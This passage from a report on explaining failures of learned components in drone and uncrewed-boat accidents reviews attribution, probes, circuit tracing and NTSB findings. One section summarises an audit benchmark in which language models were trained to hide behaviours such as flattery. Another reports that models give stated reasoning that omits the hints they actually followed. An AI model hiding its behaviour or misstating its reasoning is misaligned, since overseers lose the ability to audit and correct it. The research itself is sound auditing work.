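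They then used necessary explanations to find a nearby scene in which the car does not crash, moving only the obstacles in the explanation. They compared this with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past runs which scenes are likely to pass. Each method had 400 runs. In LiteRacer, the new method and random changes always found a safe scene, while DeCaF sometimes failed. The new method's scenes were closer to the original. On one long, narrow track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.34 for the new method, 0.62 for DeCaF and 1.43 for random changes. In MetaDrive, every method sometimes failed, but the new one succeeded most often.

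A scenario that avoids the accident is more useful to an investigator when it closely matches what happened. If moving one buoy by half a metre prevents a collision, the buoy's position clearly mattered, but if the investigator has to rearrange the whole harbour, almost any of the changes could be responsible.

Both papers explain a crash by identifying obstacles but don't explain why the network steered badly around them, so they answer only part of the third question. Their methods still show an engineer which scene to study, and they work even when the supplier of a component won't disclose its contents.

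### How far to trust the simulator

In the King's experiments, the crashes happened in the same simulator that the researchers used to explain them, so it reproduced the conditions perfectly. After a real collision, investigators have to build a simulation of what happened, and a counterfactual test is reliable only to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

A recording can replace a simulator only briefly. If the ship in the test turns two seconds earlier than the real ship did, its camera points at water that nobody recorded. From then on, a simulator has to generate every image, and it has to model the ship's handling, the waves, the haze and the other vessel correctly. Yaacov and colleagues assume stationary obstacles, but the skipper of a fishing boat might also have turned on seeing the ship turn. The test result would then depend on a guess about what the skipper would have done.

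Both papers also assume that the same scene always produces the same run, but Valle and colleagues found that real runs can vary. If removing the haze lowered the chance of a collision from 100% to 50%, a single rerun without haze would still have an even chance of ending in a collision, which would wrongly suggest that the haze played no part. The guided search would therefore need several runs at each step instead of one.

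A sensible first check is whether the simulator reproduces the actual accident, including details that nobody used to set it up. Airbus's simulation of the Qantas upset passed such a check. A simulator that passes may still be wrong about situations that never occurred. Tests that change only a small detail, such as the contrast of one recorded image, are therefore safer to rely on than tests that require simulating the next minute of the voyage.

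### Attribution methods

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output. For a camera image, these scores are usually shown as a heat map, with the highest in bright colours. If investigators apply such a method to the fishing boat's score of 0.31, they might find that glare on the water lowered it more than anything else.

One common approach is to remove a region *S* from the image *x* and measure the change in the network's output *f*:

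score of *S* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *S*)

Other methods use the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. The two-pixel network that measures contrast shows how much the choice of method matters. It outputs 0.5 when the pixels are 0.8 and 0.3.

| Method | Bright pixel | Dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient multiplied by brightness | 0.8 | −0.3 |
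| Replace the pixel with black (0) | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Replace the pixel with mid-grey (0.5) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

These scores are all calculated correctly, but the dark pixel lowers the output in three rows and raises it in the last. There is no neutral way to leave a pixel out of an image, so someone has to choose what replaces it. None of the rows shows that the network measures contrast, because contrast is a relation between pixels and each row lists a separate score for each pixel.

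*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of these methods to choices researchers did not state, including the replacement value. Replacing part of a picture can produce an image unlike any real one, so the network reacts to the black square rather than the missing boat. The paper also warns against reading the scores as causes when the method was not designed to find them.

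### Testing attribution on known answers

Researchers can check a heat map against the true explanation if they first build a network or a data set in which they know what matters to the decision. Investigators cannot make this check because they don't know the true explanation.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing attribution methods by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. The heat map should then change completely, since the network has lost what it learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, failed the test because its maps mostly traced the edges in the picture whatever the weights were. In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some widely used methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can do no better than guessing at how a network would behave if the input changed. Their proof does not establish how often this happens.

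Recent tests measure the performance of attribution methods more directly. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, generated artificial images, tables and time series from separate components. An earlier data set of this kind consists of drawings of birds with removable beaks and wings. Because researchers control how each drawing is made, they can remove only a wing and record how much the network's output changes, which gives the correct score for that wing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared the scores from nine widely used attribution methods with correct scores of this kind and found significant limitations in the methods.

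Earlier evaluations could mislead because a common measure, fidelity, captures only how well an explanation reproduces the network's outputs. Several explanations can score high on fidelity yet disagree about why the network produced those outputs. A supplier that reports only high fidelity has therefore not shown that its explanations are right.

*WOMBAT* (2026) found large differences between methods. It tested them on networks that detect particular groups of atoms in molecules, so the atoms that deserved high scores were known in advance. Gradient-based methods and a version of SHAP did well, but GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, which were designed for this kind of network, mostly scored no better than random. Camera images differ greatly from molecules, so an investigator can't assume that the same methods would do best on them. Before applying a method to the accident, the investigator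 should plant a known fault in a copy of the detector and see whether the method finds it.

Even a perfect heat map can miss the cause of an error if the cause lies in the training data. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to tell sheep from cows. The researchers put an artificial patch in some of the training images, and the network came to rely on it to recognise sheep, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method, could not reveal this because the test image contained no patch to highlight. A method that traced the error back to the training images did highlight the patch, and gave it more weight when more of those images contained it.

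Similarly, if nearly every fishing boat in a training set is under way, the network may learn to recognize boats by their wakes and miss one that is drifting. A heat map of the accident image would show the hull and waves, but not that the network missed the boat because it had no wake.

### Concept probes

A concept probe tests whether a network internally represents something a person can name, such as haze. To build one, researchers collect images with and without haze and record the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of the network produces for each image. They then fit a simple formula that uses these numbers to separate the two groups. This gives them a direction in the layer's activations and a measure of how accurately it separates hazy images from clear ones.

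High probe accuracy shows only that the layer contains information about haze, which the network may not use. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues added a test of whether moving the activations slightly along the concept's direction would raise or lower the final score. Applied to a detector, the test gives the share of boat images for which moving the activations toward "haze" would lower the boat's score. Investigators could also remove the haze direction from the accident image's activations and rerun the later layers. If the score rose from 0.31 to above 0.5, that would be much better evidence than the probe's accuracy that the network used the haze information.

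A probe finds only the concepts somebody thought to test for, so researchers have tried to find concepts automatically with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild a layer's activations by adding up a few patterns from a long list it has learned. People, or another AI system, then look at the inputs that activate each pattern and give it a label, such as "water" or "horizon".

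Two sets of tests, mostly on language models, suggest that a sensible label is weak evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that had important parts fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their patterns, against 0.90 for the trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from a few patterns, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing the network's behaviour. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) instead gave random weights to the network under study. An autoencoder applied to that network could still produce patterns that scored nearly as well as those from a trained network. Some of the order that people find in the patterns may therefore come from the data and not from anything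 the network learned.

Both results show that the usual scores don't distinguish real discoveries from patterns that look meaningful by chance, though trained autoencoders may still find something real. An investigator who finds a pattern labelled "haze" therefore still has to change it and see whether the detector's answer changes.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing follows a signal through the network to find which internal parts carried it to the output. It produces a diagram in which points represent units or patterns and lines show how strongly each one affected the next.

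One basic technique is to run the network on two inputs and copy an internal value from one run into the other. The contrast network is small enough to work through by hand. In clear air the pixels are 0.8 and 0.3, the unit *h*₁ is 0.5, *h*₂ is 0 and the output is 0.5. White haze that lets through a fifth of the light changes the pixels to 0.96 and 0.86, so *h*₁ and the output both fall to 0.1. Copying *h*₁ from the clear run into the hazy one restores the output to 0.5, while copying *h*₂ changes nothing, so the haze lowered the output through *h*₁.

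In a detector with millions of weights, a program has to repeat this for many units, and the diagram has to leave out small effects to stay readable. The diagram might show that units that respond to edges did so only weakly in the haze, so units that combine edges into the shape of a hull hardly responded. That would be close to the explanation a designer needs.

Tracing shares some problems with the other methods. Its result depends on which image the investigators use for comparison, just as attribution scores depend on the replacement pixel. Diagrams built from an autoencoder's patterns are reliable only if those patterns are real. Even a correct diagram may not show where to repair the system. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a related technique on language models and concluded that the middle layers stored facts. They proposed editing those layers, but later researchers questioned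 whether the layers found by tracing were the best ones to edit.

### Searching for planted faults

The methods so far had to identify a known pattern or signal. An investigator has a harder job, because there is no list of possible causes to check. One of the largest tests of this wider task, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used language models, which generate text. It gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or promoting a country's interests, and trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each examination and succeeded if any of them was right.

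| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Best method that used only the model's text | 58.0% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best method was to have a second language model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to examine, but the rate stayed at about 34% on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

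Part of the problem was using the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good clues when tested separately but still not help the automated investigator, which sometimes ignored the tool, could not pick the clue out of the noise or drew no hypothesis from it. Human experts might do better. A boat detector also has no training in concealment and has a narrower job than a language model, so these percentages do not predict how often investigators would succeed after a collision. The results still give some reason to start with varied tests of behaviour and use the internal methods to suggest further tests.

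### Stated reasoning

If a language model helped to plan the voyage, investigators may also have its written reasoning, which is much easier to read than activations. However, the written reasoning may not match what drove the output. When researchers slip a hint into a question, models often follow the hint but give a plausible argument that leaves it out. Models that Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained to hide certain behaviours kept showing those behaviours while rarely admitting to them. This shows that a model's stated reasons can differ from what drives its output, but not how often they differ in ordinary use. Investigators can therefore treat the written reasoning as a source of claims to check. If the log gives fog as the reason for a change of course, they can remove the fog from the input and see whether the model still changes course.

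## What investigators found in drone and uncrewed boat accidents

As of late November 2026, no official investigator appears to have published a report that traces an aircraft or ship accident to a learned component's error and explains that error. Investigators have attributed several drone and uncrewed boat accidents to conventional software or to how people set up, tested and supervised the craft. In other cases, they recorded that a drone hit an obstacle but did not establish why it failed to avoid it.

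### Two Amazon drones that shut down in the air

Amazon's MK30 is a delivery drone with six propellers that takes off vertically and then cruises like an aeroplane. On 16 December 2024, Amazon was flying two of them at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad. About 217 feet up, it cut power to all six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, the second MK30 did the same at 183 feet.

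The NTSB's probable cause, as copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, attributes a loss of engine power to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The software switched the motors off because it registered the drone as being on the ground. In most accident reports, a loss of engine power means that an engine failed or ran out of fuel.

The false altitude came from a lidar, which measures height by timing a laser pulse to the ground and back. From 217 feet (66 metres), the round trip takes about 440 nanoseconds. A pulse reflected by something a metre below the drone returns after about 7 nanoseconds, so the drone appears to be almost on the ground. According to DroneDJ (2025), the update had made the lidar more sensitive, and in rain it falsely indicated that the drones had landed. Raindrops reflect a little laser light, so a more sensitive lidar could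 plausibly register them as the ground.

Accounts differ on whether it was raining. Bloomberg described light rain and attributed its account of the false sensor readings to the NTSB. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. If there was no rain, something else must have caused the false readings. Amazon later said that dust at its Phoenix-area site could cause inaccurate altitude data in "extremely rare cases", but nobody has publicly linked dust to the Pendleton crashes.

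The trigger is therefore uncertain, but there is still strong evidence that the software update was at fault. Two unrelated hardware faults four minutes apart would be a remarkable coincidence, so the drones probably failed for a shared reason, and both were running the new software.

The public argument has instead been about squat switches, which are common in landing gear. The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had two of them, metal prongs underneath that pushed in when it touched down. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two switches, detected one. In mid-air, both switches would have been out, so a false lidar reading alone would not have stopped the motors.

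Amazon has not publicly explained why it left the switches off the MK30. The designers may have thought them less useful because the MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet, whereas the MK27 was meant to be able to land in customers' gardens.

Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's reporting "misleading". She said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident, and that the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors. She has a point, because the account of the voting rule comes from one unnamed person and a drone with switches could have failed in some other way. But the rule as described is simple enough to check by hand, and it would have caught this particular error.

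Amazon's fix also supports the criticism. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reports that the company now uses "multiple sensor inputs" to keep false readings from causing crashes. Kudrna told Bloomberg that after this change, one errant lidar reading could no longer cause an accident, which implies that it could have before.

Investigators therefore established what happened at Pendleton and which part gave the wrong output. They only partly answered the third question. They identified the update, but there is no settled public account of what the lidar detected. Press reports answer the fourth question, why a false altitude could stop the motors in flight, but the probable cause does not. Nothing published indicates that a learned component was involved.

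### Drones that hit obstacles

The later MK30 crashes are more relevant to learned components, because in them the drone failed to avoid something. The drone has an emergency routine called a safe contingent landing. According to FLYING, it starts this routine when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, and uses an onboard perception system to look for a clear place to land.

Amazon tested this routine at Pendleton on 21 February 2025. NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) describes how Amazon staff deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area and an employee flew a small commercial drone above the hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but it struck the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned takeoff, began to oscillate and crashed.

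The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. This mostly restates what happened. The perception system may have missed the cart or misjudged its distance, or the planner may have failed to act on a correct detection. Each of these faults would need a different repair. The NTSB also did not explain the second take-off in its report.

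The NTSB did not travel to the site, and Amazon told it there had been no mechanical failure. The NTSB's findings list "Aircraft control - Pilot" as a personnel issue, although the MK30 takes off, flies and lands by itself. The report form also has fields for the pilot's age, licences and flying hours, which the NTSB (2025) filled in, including 215 hours on the MK30. It entered the aircraft's category as "helicopter". A form like this is better suited to recording a pilot's mistake than a detector's error.

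The next collisions happened during deliveries. On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the boom of the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation* reported that both agencies opened investigations. The facts the NTSB gathered on the first drone, copied in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025), allow a fairly exact timeline:

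| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstructions |
| 7:30 to 8:00 | The crane's crew raises the boom |
| 9:47:10 | The first drone climbs away |
| 9:49:03 | Its data end about 150 feet west of the crane, at about 200 feet |
| About 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

*October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (NTSB Reports, 2025) gives the time of the second impact. The weather was clear and calm, with ten miles of visibility.

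Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, and a crane can go up between scans. The planned route was at about 200 feet, and the operator estimated that the crane's boom reached 197. The first drone reached the crane less than two minutes after take-off. If the second drone took about as long, it took off several minutes after the first had stopped transmitting, so losing the first drone did not keep the second off the route.

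In its narrative, the NTSB does not state whether either drone's sensors detected the boom. The reported heights don't settle the question either. The crane operator estimated that the drones hit at 150 to 165 feet, well below the first drone's last recorded height. Either an estimate is wrong or the drone had started to descend, perhaps because it had detected something. FLYING reports that the second drone descended from about 200 feet to 60 feet before contact was lost, but it is unclear whether the drone hit the crane before or after that descent.

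Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, an aggregator's summary, says Amazon's internal review found no system faults and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. Even if the summary is accurate, a drone that was never required to detect a crane in cruise flight could hit one with every part working as specified, as in Perrow's system accidents. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem".

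The public record contains even less about three more MK30 accidents. On 18 November 2025 in Waco, Texas, a drone clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery, then made a safe contingent landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) looked into it, but the NTSB called it a "non-action event" and declined to investigate. In early 2026 another MK30 crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* reports that Amazon was investigating the cause itself.

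The third accident resembles the first. On 20 November 2026, a drone had just delivered a package in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, when it hit a cable while climbing and lost a propeller. It came down on a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines (The Machine Record, *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, 2026). Four days later, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reported that the FAA had opened an investigation.

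Overhead cables are thin and can be hard to see in a camera image, so a learned detector might have missed them in both accidents. The drones might also have had no sensor pointing toward the cables during the climb. No published finding shows which explanation is correct, and nobody outside Amazon can yet say whether the two cable strikes had the same cause.

### The Orlando drone show

Investigators learned much more about a drone accident in Orlando, Florida, in December 2024. One of a fleet of small drones performing a holiday light show over Lake Eola struck a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The NTSB published its final report on 15 September 2026, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises it.

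The show began with its flight area 59 feet out of position, closer to the spectators. The pilot also had not updated the geofence, a virtual boundary for the drones, so the safety distance was shorter than the company's standard. The drone that hit the boy flew for less than a minute. It climbed to about 138 feet, hovered, then descended at up to 66 mph. It crossed the boundary and was moving at about 45 mph when it struck him.

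The pilot had worked on about 300 shows. He lost control of 43 drones during this one and chose to continue because he thought intervening might create further hazards. He told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have prevented the accident. The company, Sky Elements, accepted the findings and agreed that its crew had not followed its procedures.

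This case answers the fourth question well. The drones had a boundary as a safeguard, but people had put it in the wrong place. As far as is known, no learned component was involved, and an investigator can check for a misplaced boundary by comparing two sets of coordinates.

### Uncrewed boats

The clearest official findings on an uncrewed boat concern one that made no decisions. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat ran into a 15.7-foot research craft, a SeaTrac SP-48 owned by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), on Lake Erie a few miles off Monroe, Michigan. The craft jammed in the boat's propeller gear, and the boat's operator had minor injuries. In its first notice of the collision, NOAA (2024) described the craft as an "autonomous vehicle" and reported that the Coast Guard wanted details of the craft's collision avoidance system.

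The NTSB published its report on the Lake Erie collision on 27 October 2026. Schuler's *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (2026) explains that the craft could not assess nearby traffic or act to avoid it. It was in a mode called "adapted hold", in which it returned to preset waypoints if it drifted more than 150 feet, according to Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026). A remote pilot was supposed to watch for traffic and avoid it, but he was only monitoring the craft passively. He was working from home, with the craft's navigation cameras and video recording switched off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*.

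The man steering the recreational boat had six decades of experience but little chance of seeing the SP-48. It was an hour before sunset, he was travelling at about 20 knots, and only a foot of the SP-48's hull stood above the water in three-foot waves. Its fibreglass body would have returned little radar signal, and it had no horn or other sound signal. He had his radar, chart plotter and AIS receiver switched off, which the rules allow on a boat of that size. The Maritime Executive notes that AIS, the radio system by which vessels report their positions, would have shown him the craft.

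The NTSB issued six recommendations. It asked SeaTrac to make the SP-48 easier to notice. It asked NOAA to test whether operators of other vessels can detect its uncrewed craft, and to match the level of monitoring to each craft's actual autonomy, operating area and mode. It asked the Coast Guard to develop national standards for how noticeable uncrewed vessels must be and how well they must avoid collisions and navigate safely, and to write those standards into regulations. No such standards existed for US inland and territorial waters.

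The third question hardly arises here. The craft held its position as its operators had told it to, and no part gave a wrong output. The press and the first official notice had both used words that suggested the craft was making choices. It took an investigation of over two years to establish publicly that it was not capable of making them.

In another collision, on the Patapsco River in Maryland in August 2024, the uncrewed vessel's anti-collision system was disabled for a test, according to the US Coast Guard's document on the accident, which lists five contributing factors. Because the system was off, the collision isn't evidence of how well it works. It is relevant to how the operators ran the test, since people had to do the system's job.

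Two uncrewed boats collided during a US Navy test off California in July 2025, and the public account comes mainly from journalists. Reuters reported on 20 August 2025 that one boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat hit its starboard side, rode over the deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the boats. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) used the video to identify the stalled boat as probably Saronic's Corsair and the moving one as BlackSea's GARC.

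A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. The Maritime Executive says someone sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". An unnamed source with direct knowledge of the matter told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error. The software failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier.

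These accounts are compatible, since a command sent by mistake may pass through software that should have blocked it. A communication failure might also explain why the first boat stalled. But the accounts don't establish the most important fact about the collision, which is whether the second boat detected the first. On video, the collision would look the same whether the detector missed the stalled boat, the planner failed to respond to it, or a message was lost.

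The Navy and both builders declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product. The pause suggests that officials had concerns about the software, but it does not establish that the software caused either accident.

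### Poor supervision or unexamined software

The table sets out how far the public findings answer the four questions. None of them shows that a learned component was involved.

| Accident | What happened? | Which part gave the wrong output? | Why did it? | Why did harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, December 2024 | Answered | Altitude sensing | In part | Disputed |
| Pendleton, February 2025 | Answered | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |
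| Tolleson | Mostly answered | Not answered | Not answered | In part |
| Waco, Richardson, Huntington Woods | In outline | Not answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| Orlando | Answered | Show settings | In part | Answered |
| Lake Erie | Answered | None | Does not arise | Answered |
| Patapsco River | Answered | Anti-collision system was off | Does not arise | Answered |
| US Navy test | From video | Anonymous source only | Not answered | Not answered |

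This record can be read as showing that most accidents with automated craft come from poor supervision and careless testing, so better software would have made little difference. The Lake Erie accident supports this reading well, because the craft had no collision-avoidance software and nobody was keeping a proper lookout for it, and the Orlando accident supports it too. In the Pendleton accident of December 2024, the software was at fault, but it was a recent update that Amazon was still testing.

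But supervision nearly always counts as a cause, whatever else failed, because a human supervisor is a backup, like the second sensor in design A of the ship. If an attentive person could have stopped the accident, their inattention passes the but-for test even when the detector also failed.

A reader who counted only probable causes would classify the Uber crash in Tempe as a supervision failure and miss the software's role. A long list of accidents attributed to supervision is therefore weak evidence that the learned components worked.

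Alternatively, investigators may stop at supervision and testing because the software is too hard to examine. They did stop early in several cases. The NTSB's findings on the February 2025 crash omit why the drone hit the cart, and its narrative on Tolleson omits what the drones detected. There also appears to be no public report in which investigators replayed a drone's or boat's learned detector after an accident and found that it had worked correctly. The official record therefore doesn't establish whether these components were at fault.

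How deeply investigators look seems to depend mainly on how much harm was done and who controls the evidence. The difficulty of the software is a poor explanation for most of these gaps. The NTSB declined the Waco case because the accident was too minor, before anyone had tried to examine the software. The February 2025 crash happened on a closed range and hurt nobody. Public silence about the Navy collision has more to do with who owned the boats than with how their software worked. In Tempe, where a woman died, the NTSB did examine the software and released more than 400 pages of documents (Insurance Journal, 2019).

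Tempe gives the second reading some support, because the NTSB explained the written rule behind the bad path predictions but not the changing labels. Even a thorough investigation stopped where methods for neural networks would have been needed. The difficulty is real, but few investigations of drones or boats have gone far enough to encounter it.

On this evidence, poor supervision and testing explain the Lake Erie and Orlando accidents, and probably the Patapsco one, but not yet why MK30s keep hitting things. The two cable strikes would be a good place to look because they were alike and did little damage. If Amazon kept the sensor data, its engineers could replay both climbs and find out whether the detector missed a cable that was in the sensors' view. If the detector didn't miss it, either the cable was outside the sensors' view or the planner did not act on the detection.

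## How designers redesign when the cause is uncertain

Amazon could prevent further cable strikes without finding out why its drones hit the first two. For example, it could refuse to deliver to any address with an overhead cable near the drop point.

Designers often change a system before anyone has explained the accident, partly because the rest of the fleet keeps operating while investigators work, and partly because blocking a harmful output usually takes less knowledge than explaining it. Qantas had an interim version of the corrected algorithm on all its A330s about two years before the final report on flight 72, which still did not identify the trigger.

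### What authorities must know before they act

Aviation authorities can force a change through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or restrict aircraft. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues a directive when it finds that an unsafe condition exists in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance, and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. The FAA does not have to establish a cause for either finding.

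EASA's rule is slightly stricter, because the unsafe condition must result from a deficiency in the aircraft or in something installed on it. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) applies the same test in *21.A.3B Airworthiness directives*. The authority has to find that the problem is in the machine, not in the crew's training, for example, but it doesn't have to explain how the deficiency arose. The UK rule also defines a directive as a response to evidence that safety "may otherwise be compromised", so the authority doesn't need certainty.

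Every copy of a software version is identical, so it is easy to show that other aircraft are likely to have the same condition. This can be harder with hardware. The sensor unit on the Qantas aircraft probably had a slight weakness that few of the other 8,000 units shared, and nobody could tell which ones did.

A draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* describes how the agency's staff should act before they have a full diagnosis. If the danger is immediate, they can issue an emergency directive, which at first binds only the owners and operators who receive it directly. They can also label a directive an "interim action". The manual's sample wording for a case of cracking requires operators to inspect their aircraft and report what they find. The inspections help protect passengers, and the FAA uses the reports to learn about "the nature, cause, and extent of the cracking"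 before it decides on a final repair.

When an emergency justifies urgent action, FAA staff generally cannot use it to impose a slower, permanent modification as well. They must justify each action separately and allow public comment on the permanent one if there is time. The rule is meant to protect the public's right to comment, but it also gives engineers time to learn more before the FAA orders a permanent change. Anyone may also propose a different remedy that provides an acceptable level of safety, but they need the FAA's approval to use it.

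### What each measure requires

Designers have eight main measures available. The table shows which of the four questions about an accident they need to answer before they can sensibly use each measure.

| Measure | What happened? | Which part gave the wrong output? | Why did it? | Why did harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to older software | Yes | Roughly | No | No |
| Hand-written rule or filter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
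| Extra sensor or vote | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Runtime monitor | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrower operating limits | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Closer human supervision | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Removing the learned component | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Designers need a full explanation of why the part failed only if they plan to retrain it. Retraining is the most obvious response to a neural network's error, but neural network failures are also the hardest to explain.

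### Rollback

In a rollback, engineers reinstall an earlier version of the software, or the earlier weights if the component is learned. They need evidence that the problem came with a particular version, but they don't need to find the faulty line of code. A rollback can be quick, as it was for the A320s after JetBlue flight 1230.

If designers roll back to an older version of the software, that version may have faults of its own, including the ones that engineers wrote the new version to fix. It may also no longer work with parts that have changed since. If the new version did not cause the accident, the rollback leaves the cause in place, and the operator may not find out until the next accident.

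A software fault in the Boeing 737 MAX shows why airlines like to roll back software and why they sometimes can't. The fault is in the flight management system, conventional automation that guides the aircraft along its planned route. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported on 26 September 2026 that the fault could, in rare circumstances, disengage automatic guidance when a crew abandoned a landing. Versprille (2026), in *FAA panel finds Boeing 737 Max software glitch poses no safety risk*, reports that the autopilot then switches to a simpler way of controlling pitch, which gives the crew more to do at a busy moment.

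Southwest, United, American and Alaska said they flew no aircraft with the faulty version, and United said it was not accepting new ones that had it. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said US airlines had avoided the latest software for years because of several glitches. They preferred a version nearly a decade old. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reported that Boeing was reverting the software so it could keep delivering aircraft.

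On 2 October, an FAA review board decided that the fault was not a safety risk, because pilots kept full control and had clear indications of what was happening. Without an unsafe condition, the FAA had no grounds for a directive, so it planned an information bulletin instead. On 20 October it certified the largest model, the MAX 10 (CAPA, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026), without first requiring a fix. The airlines could avoid the new software without a finding of danger, because they had an older version they trusted more.

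That option is not available for every aircraft. Ostrower notes that the MAX 10 and the smaller MAX 7 both rely on the latest versions. The fault first appeared in service in November 2024 at the Canadian airline WestJet. WestJet is also due to be the first to fly the MAX 10, in early 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *FAA Clears Boeing’s MAX 10 After Long Wait*.

### Rules and filters

A filter rejects a reading or command that can't be right. When Amazon's first drone cut its motors at Pendleton, it was 66 metres up and its software registered it as being on the ground. Even in free fall from a hover, the drone would have needed

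√(2 × 66 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 3.7 seconds

to get there. A rule that ignored any faster drop in measured height would have rejected a sudden false zero, and its author would not have needed to know whether rain, dust or something else had fooled the lidar. But if the reading had crept down over ten seconds, the rule would have accepted it.

Designers can also apply a rule to a neural network's output. Lowering the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would have kept the fishing boat, which scored 0.31, on the list, even if nobody could explain the score. It would also keep more waves and reflections on the list, and a boat that keeps stopping for waves is of little use and may be a hazard to others.

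A rule is reliable only in situations its author foresaw. The A330's algorithm used a 1.2-second hold to filter out spikes, but two spikes with the wrong spacing got through.

A rule can also block an action that the craft needs. *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (Harper, October 2000) describes a Lufthansa A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993. Deploying the wing panels that help slow the aircraft after landing could be disastrous in flight, so the software released them only when both main landing gears carried weight or the wheels were spinning fast enough. On a wet runway, with one side touching down first, neither condition was met for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end and two people died. Amazon's software made the opposite error and treated a flying drone as landed. Making one of these errors less likely often makes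 the other more likely.

### Extra sensors and votes

An extra sensor gives the software something to compare a suspect reading with. With two sensors, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which. With three, the software can go with the majority. If each sensor is wrong with probability *p*, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

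For *p* = 0.01, this is about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single sensor. The MK27, Amazon's earlier drone, reportedly used a vote like this to decide whether it had landed.

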